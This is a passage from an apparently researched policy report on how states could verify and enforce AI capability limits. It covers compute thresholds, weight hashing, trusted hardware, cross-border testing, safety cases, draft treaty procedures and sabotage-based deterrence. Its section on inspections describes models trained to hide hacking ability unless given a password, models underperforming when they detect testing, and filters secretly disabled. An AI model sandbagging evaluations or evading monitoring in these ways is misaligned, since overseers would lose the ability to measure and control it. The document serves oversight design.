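A state could also divide its chips among many small sites instead of using one large site. The 29,000 H100s would fit into 58 sites with 500 chips each, drawing about 0.65 megawatts per site. Training across scattered sites has usually been less efficient, but methods are improving, and a state that wants to hide a run may accept the inefficiency. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may have to monitor data centres with only hundreds of chips. Chip tracking from the factory and whistleblowers would still work against scattered sites, but satellites would be much less useful.

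Lowering the limit as training methods improve would require inspecting far more chips. Shavit calculates that catching a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP among ten million H100s would mean examining 2.4 million chips a year, about 400 times as many as for a run of 1.3 × 10^26. Baker and colleagues conclude that states probably cannot enforce a fixed limit forever. They propose using verification to oversee the most advanced models while governments prepare defences, and suggest that rules on making and acquiring chips could extend that period.

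A limit on single training runs would also do little about models that already exist. If Larkfield had finished Heron before the agreement, it could make the model more dangerous with a small amount of further training, or run thousands of copies at once, without starting another large training run. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect that agreements may eventually also have to cover later stages of training and the use of finished models.

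## Verifying a model's capabilities and safeguards across borders

Most company thresholds concern what a model can do, and a limit on computation is only a proxy for that. Two states that wanted to hold each other's developers to a threshold like OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity would have to test the models directly.

### Why computation is a poor guide to ability

Developers can greatly improve a model's abilities after the main training run with little extra computation. In 2025, DeepSeek described a model that at first solved about 16 percent of problems from an American mathematics competition. After reinforcement learning that took less than 5 percent as many chip-hours as the original training, it solved more than 70 percent. Having the model answer each problem many times and taking the most common answer raised the score to about 87 percent without further training.

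Suppose a treaty bans training above 10^26 FLOP, and training the model Heron took 8 × 10^25. If further reinforcement learning adds 5 percent, the total is 8.4 × 10^25, which is still legal, but Heron may now be far more dangerous. Better training methods also reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability.

What a model can do also depends on how much computation it uses while running. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking test in which one model had ten attempts at each of 79 tasks. It succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 45 of the tasks. An attacker needs only one success, and a model that succeeds one time in five has an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Astra needed 29 hours to break into a browser in OpenAI's tests, and a test that stopped after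 a day would have missed this.

### Four things an inspector has to establish

A foreign inspector who wants to know whether Larkfield is keeping its limit on Heron has four separate problems:

| What the inspector must establish | Proposed method | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the one in use | Compare codes computed from the weights | Needs a computer that both sides trust |
| The test drew out the model's full ability | Give testers time, tools and permission to retrain it | Nobody can prove that a better technique does not exist |
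| The promised protections are running | Keep every copy at monitored sites and re-check a sample of requests | A hidden copy escapes the checks |
| The company has no stronger, undeclared model | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence and chip accounting | Secret internal use may leave few traces |

### Proving that two teams examined the same model

Larkfield could pass an inspection by handing over a weaker model. To rule this out, it can use a cryptographic commitment, a short code called a hash that ties it to one exact set of weights without revealing them. The same kind of hash seals training records.

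Suppose Heron has only three weights: 12, 5 and 31. To compute a toy hash, start with 12, then multiply by 7 and add the next weight, and do the same again. The code is the remainder after dividing by 97:

12 × 7 + 5 = 89

89 × 7 + 31 = 654, which leaves a remainder of 72.

Larkfield gives both governments the code 72 before the test. A trusted computer at the test site then computes the code from the weights loaded there, and another computes it from the weights of the model that serves Larkfield's customers. If both codes are 72, the two teams examined the same model, and no inspector has seen the weights. If Larkfield had changed the middle weight to 6, the code would be 79.

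Finding a second model that matches the toy code is easy because the code has only 97 possible values. A widely used real hash has about 10^77, so in practice nobody can find a match. Hashing is also quick, taking about 17 minutes for a one-terabyte model at one gigabyte a second.

Trusting the computer is the difficult part, because a machine under Larkfield's control could print 72 whatever model it was running. Scher and Thiergart propose computing the hash inside a protected part of the chip, which would sign the result with a secret key. The hash also has to cover the software that runs the model. Even then, a match shows only what those machines are running.

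Legitimate changes also cause a problem, because developers often modify a model between outside testing and release, and any change produces a different code. Scher and Thiergart suggest a tamper-proof record of every change, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. But a small amount of further training can have a large effect, as DeepSeek's result shows, so inspectors may have to test the new version anyway.

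### Testing without exposing the model or the test

Larkfield will fear that inspectors want to steal Heron's weights. The inspectors will fear that Larkfield wants to see their questions, because it could then train Heron to fail them. The questions may also contain secrets, such as unpatched software flaws.

Both sides could use a jointly guarded site, like the one proposed for re-running training. Testers could retrain Heron there and try new attacks, and comparing hashes would confirm that Larkfield had delivered the right model. One H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13. Two eight-chip servers would be enough, and their chips would cost $480,000 at the earlier price of $30,000 each. Guarding the building and checking its equipment for spying devices would probably cost much more.

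Secure hardware could replace some of the guards. A "trusted execution environment" is a sealed-off part of a processor that runs only code both sides have approved. It hides the weights from the testers and their questions from Larkfield. When Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024, NVIDIA's version for the H100 worked on only one chip at a time, too few for such a model, and NVIDIA had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks. They estimated that a way to prove a model's identity with this hardware was one to four years away, though secure enough chips could take longer.

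With a zero-knowledge proof, Larkfield could prove that the model behind its published hash gave a certain answer, without revealing the weights or asking anyone to trust the chip. But producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer. If it took 1,000 times as much, proving the results of an hour of testing would take about six weeks on the same chips. These proofs therefore suit a few short questions better than a 29-hour attack on a browser.

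Scher and Thiergart also imagine an "evaluations bot", an AI system that the two states would build together to test Heron with full access and report only the result. The states would have to be sure that neither they nor Heron could trick it. Until such methods are ready, inspectors could watch Larkfield's staff run the tests, though this would put both sides' secrets at greater risk.

### Did the test draw out everything?

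Tests already miss abilities when a company wants to find them, and a state trying to pass an inspection could hide many more. It could train Heron to fail every hacking task unless the prompt contains a password. Heron might also underperform without being trained to if it could tell it was being tested.

A model can look safe because it failed at a task, even if it isn't deceiving its testers. In the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, testers hid malicious instructions in files that an AI agent had to read. Canadian researchers found that the models sometimes resisted the instructions better in Farsi than in English, but concluded that the models were just worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi. They expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

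In the hacking tests, a search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files, in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. The tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have lowered the scores. A state that supplied the test environment could add such faults on purpose.

Testers are more likely to expose a model's hidden abilities if they are allowed to retrain it than if they can only ask it questions. But they can never try every technique, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone will be able to prove that a sufficiently advanced model was tested thoroughly enough. A successful attack can show that Heron has crossed a limit, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it hasn't. An agreement therefore needs a rule for uncertain cases, as a company's framework does. If the agreement required proof of danger, a state could benefit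 from making its models hard to test.

### Are the protections running?

Larkfield might promise that a filter checks every request to Heron and blocks help with cyberattacks. Testing the filter for a day would not show that it was still on a month later, so inspectors could randomly sample past requests and rerun the filter on them at a trusted site.

How much inspectors can detect depends on what Larkfield has to record. Suppose the filter blocks one request in 1,000, and Larkfield switches it off and marks every request "allowed". Inspectors who re-ran 200 requests would have only an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.999^200) of exposing this, because the false record is correct for nearly all requests. They would need to re-run about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance. If Larkfield also had to record the filter's exact numerical score for each request, re-running a few would probably be enough, because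 Larkfield could not guess the scores without running the filter.

All of this assumes that inspectors know about every copy of Heron. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising solution is to keep the weights at a few monitored sites, with security that holds even against the developer's own staff. Another idea is to encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can use them. More speculatively, a monitored centre could perform one small but essential part of every calculation, so that no copy could work without it. This last approach fails if a developer can rebuild the missing part.

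The UK's AI Security Institute reported that national institutes agree on the need to test whole AI systems, including a model's filters and tools, but have not settled on how to do it.

### The model that nobody declared

Larkfield could submit Heron for inspection, pass every test honestly, and keep a stronger model for its own researchers. Baker and colleagues point out that checking public AI products would miss secret uses such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unsafe research. Inspectors would also learn little from these checks about how a developer had trained a model.

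If a state uses a very capable model widely, others may notice signs such as unusually fast automation. Scher and Thiergart warn that two of the most important uses, AI research and cyber operations, may be much harder to detect. Inspectors then depend on spies, whistleblowers, interviews and an account of how the country's chips have been used. Chip accounting, the weakest of these four checks, helps less once training is over, because running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

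### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular use. The developer writes it before developing or deploying the system. Safety cases can rest on four kinds of argument:

| Argument | What Larkfield would claim | What inspectors would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Heron is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe | Whether the tests drew out its full ability |
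| Control | Filters and monitoring would stop Heron from causing one | Whether they work and cover every copy |
| Trustworthiness | Heron could cause one but will behave well | Its behaviour, including when it does not expect a test |
| Deference | Trustworthy AI advisers judge Heron safe | Whether the advisers deserve that trust |

Scher and Thiergart sketch in an appendix how states could enforce safety cases. Larkfield would submit a plan covering Heron's design, training data, tests, filters and permitted uses, and an international body would approve or reject it. Inspectors would then rerun parts of the training, confirm that the tests used the right model, and check the filters at the sites that hold the weights. A tamper-proof log of experiments would stop Larkfield from deleting bad results, though Larkfield could still run experiments without logging them.

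Larkfield would have reasons to depart from its plan. The experiments and monitoring cost money, and approval covers only the uses in the safety case. If the case covers AI research inside Larkfield, the company is not allowed to use Heron to run a pharmaceutical business, however profitable that would be.

A safety case can include details that a single threshold leaves out, but it also gives governments more to dispute. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether one risk report supported its conclusion, even though they were cooperating. Officials from a rival state would have an extra motive to reject Larkfield's argument, because that would delay Heron. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could probably verify that a developer was following its safety case if the necessary technology existed. But a developer could fully follow a flawed safety case, so whether the case is correct is a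 separate scientific question.

### What national institutes have tested together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has come closest to cross-border testing so far. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member.

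The network carried out two joint exercises in 2025, after a pilot in November 2024. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers the multilingual part of the February exercise, which tested whether models' protections held up in languages including French, Farsi, Korean and Mandarin. In Kiswahili, models sometimes added a warning but still gave part of the harmful instructions. Another part of the exercise dealt with cybersecurity.

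The July exercise tested AI agents, which can use tools as well as answer questions. No Chinese or American body took part, although the tests again included Mandarin. Singapore led tests in English and eight other languages of whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. Two AI models judged the agents' behaviour, and human annotators checked their judgements. In Farsi, the AI judges disagreed with the annotators in 22 and 27 percent of cases.

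Britain led the hacking tests and ran them with Australia and the EU's AI Office. The three teams began with the same tools, ten attempts per task, and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each then varied different settings, such as the instructions, the tools, or the randomness of the model's answers. Most changes made little difference to the success rate, and doubling the token limit brought almost no extra successes. More randomness lowered the success rate of one of the two models, but the report's analysis and its list of key findings differ on which one.

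These results come from two openly available models and may not apply to stronger ones such as Astra. But they show why a treaty would have to specify test conditions in detail. In the fraud and privacy tests, one model's pass rate in English was 57 percent in the Canadian analysis and 60 percent in the French one. If a treaty required 58 percent, the two governments would disagree about whether the model complied.

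In November 2026, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found no published joint exercise after the one in July 2025 (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*). The network did complete its first guide to good testing practice in July 2026. In October, Britain and Canada agreed to explore coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

### From scientific testing to checking a rival

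Even allies do not always give each other access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a newspaper report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give Britain's institute new models before release and then reversed the decision. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that includes CAISI, said CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

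Members of the network also depend on one another to run the tests. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks and Canada analysed results, but neither had a documented role in running a model in any of the three exercises. Allies can reasonably divide the work this way, but a state checking a rival would need to run the tests itself or at least control the equipment.

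The United States and China have only begun to discuss testing. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the creation of a formal dialogue in September. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share testing methods. Sharing methods would help them interpret each other's results but would not give either side access to the other's models.

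The joint exercises are still far from adversarial verification, because the institutes wanted to improve their methods and nobody had a reason to swap a model, hide an ability or switch off a filter. To start testing for cheating, one institute could secretly alter an open model so that it hides a hacking ability, and the others could try to discover the change. This would require no company secrets or agreement with China, and it would show how often inspectors miss deliberately hidden violations.

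## Responding to violations: treaties, agencies and sanctions

If inspectors find a hidden violation, governments still have to make the other side stop. No treaty on AI thresholds exists, so the detailed procedures for this come from proposals. One of the fullest is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could lead to human extinction, so their draft would stop the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. States could use much of its procedure to enforce a milder limit.

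### From suspicion to response

Suppose Larkfield is an American company, the United States and China have joined the agreement, and Chinese spies report that Larkfield is training a successor to Heron at a site nobody declared. The dispute would go through five steps:

| Step | What happens | Time limit | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | China decides whether to complain | None | China itself, to protect its spies |
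| Consultation | The United States acknowledges the complaint and explains the site | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain | The United States, by giving an empty answer |
| Inspection | The Executive Council orders a visit | Access within 24 hours of the order | Either Council member |
| Finding | The Council decides whether there was a violation | None | Either Council member |
| Response | The Council orders more monitoring, takes away chips, calls for sanctions or recommends force | None | Either Council member, although a state may use force alone |

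The Executive Council would at first consist of only the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. The draft does not take away the accused member's vote, so the United States could block an inspection of Larkfield's site and later block a finding that it was in breach. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it.

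The veto would matter less at declared data centres, where inspectors would already be present. It would not protect other countries, which would have no vote. The procedure would therefore work worst between the two states most able to build a dangerous model. Letting either of them demand an inspection without the other's consent would be better. The draft already limits inspections to 20 a year in any one country, which would prevent constant harassment.

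A state with "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence in violation of the agreement may take "Protective Actions" without anyone's approval. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. The state must first try measures such as sanctions if there is time, and must publicly explain what would make it stop. The other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but a Council member can veto any finding that its own action went too far.

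The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. That justification is weak, because Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. A nuclear-armed country whose data centre had just been destroyed might also retaliate, regardless of any treaty it had signed.

Scher and colleagues answer that states will protect themselves with or without a treaty, and that written rules may prevent some misuse of force. They cite Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so these attacks are poor evidence of what would happen between the United States and China.

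### What the draft would limit

The draft sets its limits in FLOP, because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from approved exceptions |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

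The ban starts at a hundredth of the threshold in California's law and would have stopped DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities, with inspectors on site. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely to run existing models. Sixteen H100s outside these facilities would have to run efficiently for about two years to reach the banned level of computation. Countries would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

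The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable, because better methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. Each country would track researchers in related fields, and American and Chinese officials would interview some of them.

A country could leave the agreement after giving 12 months' notice, but in that time it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its machines for making advanced chips. A country that wanted to race would have little reason to comply, and Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, or data centres in third countries that could confiscate them.

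### Is it feasible, and is it worth the cost?

The chip limit would be hard to enforce. By the draft's estimates, finding a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy, and finding one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy. It is unclear whether inspectors could find 1,000 chips, and groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A few researchers with ordinary computers could also work on new methods in secret.

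The draft is meant to stop development before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, and it mostly leaves existing models in use. But since November 2025, OpenAI has released Astra, which it rates Critical in cybersecurity. An agreement signed now would also need to limit the use of such models, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would require more invasive monitoring.

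Critics can also object that the draft concentrates power. Governments would know the location of nearly all large groups of AI chips and would monitor many researchers. The United States and China could amend the agreement without any other member's consent. The draft's defence is that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a good argument against an unrestrained race, but not for giving only two countries a vote. A larger council that decided by majority would spread power and remove the veto, though the United States and China might then refuse to join.

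The third drawback is lost benefits. Existing models would keep running, and the draft allows exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. But much of the value of general models comes from uses that nobody planned. Amodei told the UN Security Council in September that Anthropic had announced a molecular discovery that might lead to a new way of editing genes, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

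Whether a halt is worth this loss depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a ten-year halt would lead to 10 million deaths by delaying medical progress, but would remove a risk of extinction. With 8 billion people alive, the halt would save more lives than it loses if the risk is above 0.125 percent (10 million ÷ 8 billion). At the 10 percent risk that Scher and colleagues use in their argument, it would save many times more lives than it loses. Someone who thought the risk was 0.01 percent would reject it. The 10 million figure is invented, and a halt that removed only part of the risk would be worth less, but disagreement about the risk will usually matter more than disagreement about the benefits.

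### How fast the response must be

Breakout time depends on how many chips a violator has on the first day. With the earlier figure of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for each H100, the times are:

| H100s available | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

If the accused state used its full five days to explain itself and the Council then ordered an inspection at once, inspectors could arrive after six days. By then, 100,000 chips could have performed 2 × 10^25 operations, or 20 times the limit. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need 29 days to reach the limit, so six days would be fast enough, but finding the site could easily take longer than 29 days.

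A country that crosses the limit would still need time to develop a dangerous ability. If that ability required 10^26 FLOP, other states would have about a month to react after the country expelled inspectors and seized 100,000 monitored chips. They would know about the breach immediately, but most sanctions take much longer than a month to have a serious effect, so they would need to have prepared a response in advance.

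States could also lengthen the breakout time with a treaty that allows only slow links between small groups of chips, so that a violator would first have to rewire the data centre. If rewiring took two months, a one-month breakout time would become three months. Destroying existing chips and the factories that make them might lengthen it to a decade or more, but the world would lose nearly everything those chips are used for. The draft keeps the chips and relies on inspection and the will to enforce.

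An agreement could save more time by making the first penalties automatic. For example, members could promise that if a country expels inspectors, they will stop all sales of chips and remote computing services to it within 48 hours, unless a majority votes not to. Under the draft's rules, the default is to do nothing when the two Council members disagree.

### Who judges, and who punishes

Other designs assign the decisions differently:

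| Design | Who decides that a state broke the limit | Main penalty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency like the IAEA | A board of member states | Sanctions through the UN Security Council | Great powers can veto sanctions |
| Certification of countries | A certifying body | Loss of trade in chips and AI services | Members may not want to cut off a major supplier |
| Pact among a few leading states | The members jointly | Whatever they agree | The accused may have a veto |
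| Reciprocal pause | Each state for itself | The others resume development | A false alarm can end it |
| Threatened sabotage | Each state for itself | Cyberattacks or military strikes | Escalation, possibly to war |

An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would give all members the same evidence, which smaller countries could not gather alone. But the nuclear agency cannot impose sanctions itself. If its board finds a country in breach, it reports this to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto sanctions. An AI agency that used the same route could act against most countries, but not against the United States or China, the two leaders in AI.

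Certification is a way to respond to violations without going through the Security Council. An international body would judge whether each country properly regulates its developers, and members would sell chips only to certified countries and buy AI services only from them. American aviation authorities similarly rate foreign regulators, and airlines from a country that fails cannot start new services to the United States. Certification would give Larkfield's customers and competitors a reason to press its government for proper enforcement. But reviewing a country's regulator takes months, so certification works better against weak enforcement than against a sudden breakout. Members would also be reluctant to decertify Larkfield's country if it supplied most of their AI.

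A pact among a few states would be quicker to negotiate and could keep sensitive evidence within a small group, but other countries would eventually have to cooperate too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. They think the two could use offers of security and computing power, or sanctions, to persuade nearly all others to join.

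A reciprocal pause, in which each side stops only while the other does, is simpler and needs no court, but a false alarm could end it. If each monthly inspection had an independent 2 percent chance of a false alarm and any alarm ended the pause, the chance of collapse would be 22 percent within a year (1 − 0.98^12) and 52 percent within three years. A second inspection before either side resumed would reduce this risk. The threat to resume may also not be credible, as in Gan's model.

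### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, which they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM). Rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive attempt to dominate the world through AI. They compare this to nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and corrupting a model to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. It adds that the threat of sabotage alone might make states restrain their own developers.

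Mutual sabotage appeals because it might work without an agreement between governments, but critics doubt that it would. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that AI lacks features that made nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas states would struggle to see how far a rival's AI had advanced, agree on what should trigger an attack, or prove who had carried out a cyberattack. MIRI, in *Refining MAIM*, agrees that the red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and doubts that the threats would be believable. MIRI prefers an international agreement, so it is not neutral, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) independently makes the same point about monitoring.

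Poor visibility is dangerous because a state could attack the wrong targets. Suppose 5 of every 100 large foreign AI projects are real attempts at dominance, and intelligence agencies correctly identify 80 percent of these but wrongly accuse 10 percent of the others. For every 100 projects, they would raise an average of 13.5 alarms, of which 4 would be correct and 9.5 false. A state that attacked after every alarm would hit the wrong target about 70 percent of the time.

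Another dispute is about who would be the aggressor. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* answers a charge by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". It argues that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive, so stopping it is self-defence. This could justify attacking a project that really was such a bid, but the attacker would rarely be sure of that beforehand.

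Sabotage is also a poor way to enforce capability thresholds. It could delay a large training run but could not reliably remove a finished model that someone had copied elsewhere. States that feared an attack would have a reason to bury or scatter their data centres, making later inspection harder. Threatening sabotage would be safer as part of an agreement than as a replacement for one, if it were a last resort after inspectors had established what was happening.

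### Chips as leverage

A less violent penalty is to stop supplying chips. Scher and colleagues report that a few companies control the supply. NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the high-speed memory that AI chips need. These companies' home governments could therefore refuse supplies to a violator if they acted together.

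The draft would use this power to attract members as well as to punish. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but countries outside the group normally could not buy from them. Buying chip-making machines would require the Council's approval even within the group, because a factory can supply a country for much longer than the few years a chip is useful.

An embargo works slowly against a country that already has chips. Suppose a country has 400,000 chips that last four years, so it loses 100,000 a year. A complete embargo would leave it with 300,000 after a year, still enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about ten days. If it made 60,000 chips a year itself, it would have 360,000. If it made 100,000, its stock would not shrink, though the embargo could still stop it from keeping pace with rivals adding chips.

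In 2025, Scher and colleagues noted that China had an emerging supply chain that already produced some notable AI chips. Domestic production gives China a growing alternative to imports, and chips made there would be harder for foreigners to count. Limits on chip-making machines therefore have a more lasting effect than limits on chips alone.

Cutting off remote access works much faster, because a company that rents chips in someone else's data centre can lose access to them in a day. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Under earlier controls, Chinese developers could use such chips abroad without importing them.

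The rule does not enforce a shared safety limit, since China has not agreed to one. It may even make chip controls less useful for enforcing such a limit. Washington cannot threaten to take away chips it already withholds, although it could offer to restore access in return for inspections. For the offer to work, China would have to believe that the United States would keep supplying chips as long as China complied. China would also need a way to penalise the United States, which has much less to fear from a chip embargo.

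### Where the politics stands

Several developers have endorsed some form of joint restraint. Hassabis supports a pause that every competitor joins, Altman has backed slower development, and Anthropic called in June for a joint slowdown that others could verify. At the Security Council in September, Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, Xinhua reported. He also said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Amodei proposed evaluation and verification systems for states and narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

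The condition that others must also stop is hard to meet. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), and a joint slowdown would also have to include Chinese developers. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that the companies could slow down without waiting for one another, saying "The race is not a law of nature" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). OpenAI's delay of Astra supports his view for pauses of a few weeks, but a year-long pause would be much harder for one company to survive.

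Governments at the same meeting disagreed more. Shang and Tan (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* that Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said rapid progress was no reason to pause. China's ambassador called for cooperation and for equal attention to development and security. Russia's representative wanted each country to decide its own controls. All three countries have a veto in the Security Council, so an agency that relied on the Council for enforcement would face serious obstacles from the start.

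*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next exchange in the two countries' new dialogue was due by November, and that they had agreed on a channel for incidents. The channel could help with the consultation step, because a government that detected something alarming could ask about it before assuming the worst. But neither country has accepted a limit that the other could accuse it of breaking.

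The Paris Call of 9 November contains more specific promises. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories nine countries, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list. Developers promise to have a way to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also commit to a common framework for testing models and managing their risks.

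However, the text does not specify when a developer must use its shutdown mechanism, so Larkfield could sign, install one and never use it. The text supports independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and it sets no penalties. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought it lacked enforcement power.

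Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to create a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he told the Security Council the next day that companies must also be accountable. Guterres cannot compel any country to take part. A year is very short for a treaty with inspections, but it may be enough to agree on common tests and incident reports.

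Companies that want a joint slowdown could make their position more credible now by signing a conditional pledge. The pledge would name the limit, the inspector and the rivals that must also sign, and it would take effect only once all those rivals had signed. Governments would have to make sure competition law allowed it. Larkfield could sign without risking its competitive position, because it would not have to stop Heron until its rivals were bound too. If a company praised joint restraint but refused to sign, or kept adding rivals to the list, outsiders would have better evidence of its intentions than its speeches provide.
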